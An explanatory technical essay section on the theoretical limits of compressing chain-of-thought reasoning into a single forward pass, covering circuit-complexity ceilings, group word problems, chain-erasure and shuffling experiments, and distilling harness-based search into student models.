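A model trained on reasoning may be more likely than its control to include working in its answers, which could bias a comparison between training methods. The model would appear to have absorbed steps that it is still writing out. Counting long answers from both models helps reveal the problem. In Ariel and colleagues' mathematics tests, 50 questions were enough to estimate a model's share of long answers accurately. Forced answers prevent the problem more directly, but the token limit has to suit the task. For HotpotQA, where some answers are long names, Ariel and colleagues raised it to 64 tokens.

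SkillReason's search model can't write out reasoning at inference because it outputs only a vector. The reranking experiment also leaves no room for written reasoning, because the score is read immediately after the stock sentence. In Kopiczko and colleagues' test, the coding agent could still write text between the empty thinking block and its command, so even the 5.1% may partly reflect written reasoning.

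## When can no training preserve the gain?

The coding agent in *CoT-Proxy* lost almost all of its gain when it had to act without thinking, but a different training method might have kept more of it. On some tasks, no training method can preserve the gain, because the answer takes more successive steps than a transformer can carry out before it has to respond. Similar limits apply when a model loses a harness, but they don't apply when it loses only a hint and can still write a long chain of thought.

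### One pass has a fixed depth

In a single pass, each layer of a transformer processes the output of the layer below, so a four-layer model performs four rounds of processing whether the prompt has 10 tokens or 10,000. A longer prompt only gives each layer more to process at once.

Writing a token adds sequential rounds of computation because the next pass can build on a result that took the whole previous pass to compute. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer makes 1,000 passes in sequence.

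Complexity theory treats a single pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Four classes of problem matter here, each containing the ones above it. In all four, circuit size grows at most polynomially with input size.

| Class | What a solution can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Looking up an entry in a table |
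| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which can count | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length; gates with two inputs | Tracking a long series of rearrangements |
| NL | Guesses, and memory that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Finding whether a route exists on a map |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. With constant precision, it can compute only functions in AC⁰. Most of the theory assumes logarithmic precision, which lets a model count. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so these limits don't conflict with the small models that learned to multiply 9-digit numbers without written steps.

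### The ceiling and the necessity theorem

He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on random inputs of length n:

ceiling = max P[C(x) = y(x)],

where y(x) is the correct answer and the maximum runs over circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ. The definition fixes d and s before n grows. Otherwise every ceiling would be 100%, because for any single length a large enough circuit could list every input with its answer.

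If the ceiling is 100%, one pass could in principle solve the task. The ceiling can also be as low as the accuracy of guessing, and partial shortcuts lead to values in between. For example, if one pass can narrow the answer to m candidates, it can choose one and be right at least 1/m of the time.

The necessity theorem concerns a model that writes a chain of thought, which an experimenter then replaces with something that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as dots, random words or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy after the replacement cannot exceed the ceiling. The proof has four steps:

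1. The experimenter discards the original chain, so the many passes that produced it have no effect on the answer.
2. A simple rule produces the replacement from the question alone, which a fixed-depth circuit can do.
3. The model reads the question and the replacement and answers in one pass, which is another fixed-depth circuit.
4. Two fixed-depth circuits in a row make one fixed-depth circuit, and by definition no such circuit beats the ceiling.

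This argument holds for any weights, so it applies regardless of the training method. It also covers models that never write a chain, including those trained by stepwise internalisation. The limit remains when the chain is replaced with a fixed number of hidden states, such as the six in CODI, because six passes have a fixed total depth.

A second theorem limits how closely a fixed-depth procedure can imitate a model's reasoning chains. The distance between the imitations and the originals must be at least the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a model has perfect accuracy on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, the distance is at least 0.98. Therefore, no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens without losing the gain.

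The theorem does not give the input length at which a particular model will fail. A deeper model corresponds to a deeper circuit and can handle longer inputs before it reaches the limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

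### A product that depends on order

Take five letters in a row, ABCDE, and two moves. Move p shifts the first letter to third place, so ABC becomes BCA. Move q does the same to the last three letters. The sequence p, q, p, q gives:

ABCDE → BCADE → BCDEA → CDBEA → CDEAB

The sequence p, p, q, q contains the same moves but ends at CAEBD, so counting the moves is not enough to find the answer.

These moves belong to a *group*, a collection in which any two moves in a row are equivalent to a single move in the collection, and every move has one that undoes it. This group, A₅, consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. In the *word problem* for a group, the input is a sequence of n moves and the answer is the single move equivalent to all of them in order. A random guess in A₅ is correct one time in 60, or 1.7%.

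A chain of thought solves the problem by writing down the arrangement after each move. A faster method combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. For 128 moves this takes seven rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the input.

Some groups need only a fixed number of rounds. Moving the minute hand of a clock by 25, 50 and 10 minutes has the same effect in any order, so a circuit can add all the numbers at once and find that 85 minutes leaves the hand at 25. Fixed depth is also enough for some groups in which order matters, because their products break down into a fixed number of counting problems. A₅ is the smallest group whose products do not break down this way. Barrington proved in 1989 that its word problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so a fixed-depth circuit that solved it would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰.

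Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit exists, but the claim is unproved. It also says only that every fixed-depth circuit fails on some sequence. To show that such circuits do no better than guessing on average, He and colleagues adapt an argument by Miles and Viola:

1. Disguise a sequence by inserting a random move and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, and another random move at each end. Merging the inserted moves with the originals gives a completely random sequence.
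2. Find the disguised product. Undoing the two moves at the ends recovers the original product.
3. Suppose a circuit beats 1/60 on random sequences by even a small amount. Run copies of it in parallel on many disguises of the same sequence. The pattern of their answers identifies the right one.

The combined circuit would have fixed depth and solve every sequence, contrary to the assumption. The usual conjecture therefore implies that, for any constant k, the ceiling for A₅ is at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ for infinitely many lengths n. A slightly stronger version implies the same bound for all sufficiently large n.

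The corresponding limit for constant-precision models does not depend on a conjecture, because AC⁰ circuits provably do almost no better than chance at computing the parity of n random bits. But a model with enough precision to count can solve parity in one pass. Huang and colleagues' parity proof is consistent with the AC⁰ limit because their transformer has log₂ k layers, so its depth grows with the task.

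The conjecture behind the A₅ result, that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. Those proofs do not settle the TC⁰ and NC¹ conjecture.

The ceiling also depends on how often each input occurs. If nearly all sequences contain at most three moves that change anything, a fixed-depth circuit can pick out those moves and multiply them. The ceiling for A₅ is then close to 100%, even though the circuit still can't solve some rare sequences.

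### What small transformers reached

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the word problems of four groups. Some models learned to write the running product after each move. Others answered in one pass, but training gave them the correct running product as a target at every position. The table shows approximate accuracy for four-layer models on sequences of 128 moves. Z₆₀ is addition modulo 60, like the movement of a clock's minute hand. In A₄ × Z₅, the order of the moves matters, but a fixed depth is enough. S₅ contains all 120 rearrangements of five objects.

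| Group | Chance | Ceiling | Trained without a chain | Trained with a chain | Trained with a chain, then chain erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ | 1.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| A₄ × Z₅ | 1.7% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 1.7% |
| S₅ | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 100% | 0.8% |
| A₅ | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% |

The A₅ results match the theorem. At every length tested, accuracy with an erased chain stayed between 1.48% and 1.88%. Reinforcement learning on final answers didn't change this. On sequences of 32 moves, models trained with GRPO and two similar algorithms scored 70.9% to 80.4% with their chains and at most 1.9% without them.

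A model's failure when its chain is erased is poor evidence about what training can achieve. On Z₆₀, the model trained to use a chain fell to chance without it, but a model trained to answer in one pass solved the task. On parity, models scored about 50% when the chain was erased, while 15 of 18 runs trained without one reached at least 99.7%.

A high ceiling also doesn't mean that training will reach it. On A₄ × Z₅, the one-pass models learned the part of the product that doesn't depend on the order of multiplication and guessed among the four remaining candidates. When the only training target was the final answer, one-pass models stayed at chance on all four groups, even on Z₆₀ with eight moves.

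Deeper models could track the product for more moves, as the theory predicts. On A₅, one-pass models with two layers could track it for about 8 moves, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. These numbers barely changed when the full sequence was longer. An internalisation method can therefore look successful on short problems and fail on longer ones of the same kind.

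In a further experiment, the models wrote a shortened chain with only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. Accuracy was at chance for every shortened chain, probably because these chains gave the models too little guidance to learn how to combine several moves at once. The theorem does not explain this failure, since a four-layer model can track 30 moves in one pass and should be able to combine two.

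### Larger models on the same problem

To test existing language models, He and colleagues wrote the word problem as a text prompt. It described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed a series of rotations, and gave a table of where each rotation leads. Qwen3-32B could generate up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then either kept that reasoning or replaced it with filler of the same length.

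| Rotations | A₅: own chain | A₅: filler | Z₆₀: own chain | Z₆₀: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| 6 | 37% | 2% | 32% | 1% |
| 8 | 29% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| 16 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm on Z₆₀, where the ceiling is 100%. Filler did as much harm there as on A₅, because the model worked through both problems one rotation at a time and didn't use the shortcut. As the sequences grew, accuracy with the full chain also fell at least as quickly on Z₆₀ as on A₅, so the decline on A₅ is not evidence of a ceiling either. These results show that Qwen3-32B depends on its chain, but not that every model would have to.

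### Erasing, truncating and shuffling a chain

Before anyone had defined a ceiling, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, or replaced the whole chain with dots.

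The effect varied widely between datasets. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

An answer can also depend on the chain without becoming more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second in how strongly truncating the chain and adding mistakes to it affected the answers, but writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point.

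Dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, but some newer models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes tests by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. This is compatible with the necessity theorem, because filler gives each layer more positions to work on but the model still answers with the depth of one pass. The gain therefore has to come from computation that can run in parallel.

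He and colleagues ran similar tests on recent reasoning models. They let a model finish its thinking, edited it, and then wrote the opening of the final answer so that the model had to complete it immediately. Without this opening, a model can resume its reasoning after the thinking block, as QwQ-32B did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Replacing the chain with filler lowered the MATH-500 scores of three distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-32B by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 69 points on the 2025 AIME and 82 on the 2024 AIME. Models trained further with GRPO behaved the same way, even when the reward was random. The table gives MATH-500 results for Qwen3-8B after 45 steps of GRPO with rewards for correct answers.

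| Content of the thinking block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own chain | 85.3% |
| The same sentences in random order | 83.9% |
| The same tokens in random order | 27.1% |
| Filler tokens | 26.6% |
| Random tokens | 24.4% |
| The question, repeated | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 30.4% |

No one knows the ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME, so these losses cannot show how much of the accuracy requires a chain. Part of the loss may come from problems like Z₆₀, which a model could learn to solve in one pass. The GRPO runs don't test this, because they rewarded answers that followed a full chain and never trained the model to answer without one.

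Shuffling the sentences in a finished chain of reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any of the four original models and benchmarks. Order matters while the model is producing the steps, since each builds on earlier ones. But a finished chain usually contains a sentence that states the answer, and the model can find that sentence in one pass wherever it is.

Truncation supports this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy closely followed the share of problems for which the remaining text already contained the answer:

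| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues argue that recovering it would require putting the tokens back in order, which is too much serial work for one pass. But they also prove that two transformers can write identical chains and yet, after a shuffle, one can keep perfect accuracy while the other falls almost to chance. A loss after shuffling may therefore reflect how the model reads unfamiliar text. Token shuffling can also break up the answer itself, because a number such as 408 may be several tokens.

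*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested an intermediate case with three other models. Shuffling whole lines lowered accuracy by less than half a point, shuffling whole words left it at 62% to 89%, and shuffling tokens reduced it to nearly zero. Models can therefore extract many answers from badly disordered text if the words and numbers stay intact. Hiding every digit reduced math accuracy to zero, while hiding the ordinary words raised it by 4.7 points.

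### Why a harness can do more than its model

A harness adds serial computation in another way, because the program can make each call depend on the results of earlier ones. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses route-finding to show how much this can add.

Suppose a map has one-way streets from S to A, S to B, B to C and C to T. The question is whether a driver can get from S to T. The model answers only one kind of query, such as "Is there a street from B to C?", which is a simple table lookup in AC⁰. The program does the rest:

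1. Start with S and ask which places have a street from it. The answers are A and B.
2. Ask the same about A and B. The only new place is C.
3. Ask about C. The new place is T, so a route exists.

For a map with N places, this procedure needs at most N² queries. The program has to store only which places it has visited and which it has just reached.

A model without the harness has to decide from the whole map whether the destination can be reached. This problem, called directed reachability, is in NL, because a solver that guesses each turn correctly needs to store only its location and the number of streets it has taken. It is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because a fixed-depth circuit can turn any other NL problem into a map. A TC⁰ solution to reachability would therefore put all of NL inside TC⁰. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every map in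 one pass.

A short chain of thought does not help. Suppose the model can write c log₂ n tokens from an alphabet of size a. The number of possible chains is then

a^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ a),

which is polynomial in n. With two symbols and ten tokens, for example, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and accept if any valid chain leads to "yes", which adds only two levels of depth. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and c = 1, the number of chains is about n¹⁶·⁶. This is still polynomial, but far too large for the argument to predict what a real model will do with a short chain.

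This result rests on a safer assumption than the A₅ result does. NL contains NC¹, so if TC⁰ does not contain NC¹, it cannot contain NL. But the result's conclusion is weaker, because it establishes only that the student fails on some maps. The student could still be right on almost all the maps that people use.

### Distilling a harness

Gai and colleagues also measured how much of a harness's benefit a student can learn. For competition mathematics, they arranged calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree, with thinking mode off. The calls at the bottom solved the problem independently. Each call above them read several solutions and wrote a new one, until a single solution remained. The students were the same model, fine-tuned to write the whole transcript, including all the attempts, in one response.

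On 500 new problems, the model alone scored about 31%. The largest tree, with 85 calls, reached 43.6%, while accuracy for same-size students levelled off near 36%. The gap between that tree and the students is 7.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 if we treat the two scores as independent. Students recovered most of the gain from small trees, but accuracy collapsed for those trained on trees with three levels of merging. Using a higher-rank adapter to train more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights added only 2.2 points.

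A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap and exceeded the teacher's accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that reproducing a harness takes a larger model than running one of its calls. But the larger model may have been better at mathematics before training. A 4-billion-parameter control trained on ordinary solutions would show how much of the student's score came from the harness.

The theorem does not directly explain this gap, because it applies to students whose chains grow only with the logarithm of the input, and these students wrote out whole transcripts. A same-size student may have failed because long transcripts are hard to learn, or because an early mistake in a response affects everything after it. The tree makes its first attempts in separate calls, which keeps them independent.

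In smaller experiments, Gai and colleagues built teachers by combining a transformer of 0.68 million parameters with a search program. The teachers solved Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target, or completed strings of nested brackets. Students the same size as the transformer did worse than their teachers, even with 20 times as many transcripts or longer training. The researchers then varied the student from 0.1 to 11.5 million parameters. With one search method on Sokoban, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the student grew, but never closed. With another, which undoes moves that seem to reduce the chance of success, the largest students beat the teacher.

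A simpler harness, which only deleted the last four brackets when a checker found a mistake, was easier to learn. Gai and colleagues report that a same-size student matched the teacher using this harness on familiar bracket frequencies, although the model without a harness already scored 94.7% there. On unfamiliar frequencies, the model without a harness scored 65.0%, the best student 68.0% and the teacher with a perfect checker 87.3%.

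One experiment tested the effect of chain length by training three-layer transformers on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. Each model learned to write only the first L steps before answering. With a harness that sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept a correct one, accuracy stayed high for every L. Without the harness, models trained on short chains did far worse, but accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps and then matched the accuracy with the harness. So in this task, a model can do without the harness if it can write nearly all of the computation itself.

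The harness in that test had an unfair advantage because it compared each candidate with the true solution. The perfect bracket checker also supplied information that no student had at inference. Some of these gaps therefore measure the effect of losing a reliable checker as well as repeated calls. The mathematics tree had no checker, so it better isolates the effect of losing repeated calls.

Some harnesses produce too much text for a student to copy in full. Gai and colleagues applied the same kind of tree to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees with five to seven calls gave no clear benefit. A tree with 40 calls gave a clear benefit, but its transcript would have had about 1.4 million tokens, and the model's context window holds 262,000. A student would have to learn from a shorter version of the search or from its results alone.

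### Removing only a hint

The model still writes a chain of thought when the hint is removed from the prompt, so the necessity theorem does not limit the model's accuracy. PrefixRL's gains on problems without prefixes are therefore compatible with every limit in this section.

But the chain has to be long enough, because a hint may contain the result of many steps that the unaided model now has to carry out itself. On A₅, the number of successive steps has to grow with the length of the sequence, so a fixed limit on response length would eventually bring accuracy back down to the ceiling. He and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the chain needs to grow at least in proportion to n/log n.

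A hint can also replace a search that is too long for any practical chain of reasoning. If a problem requires the prime factors of a very large number and the hint gives one factor, the model only has to do a single division. Training with such hints can teach the model to do the division, but without the hint it still has to find a factor.
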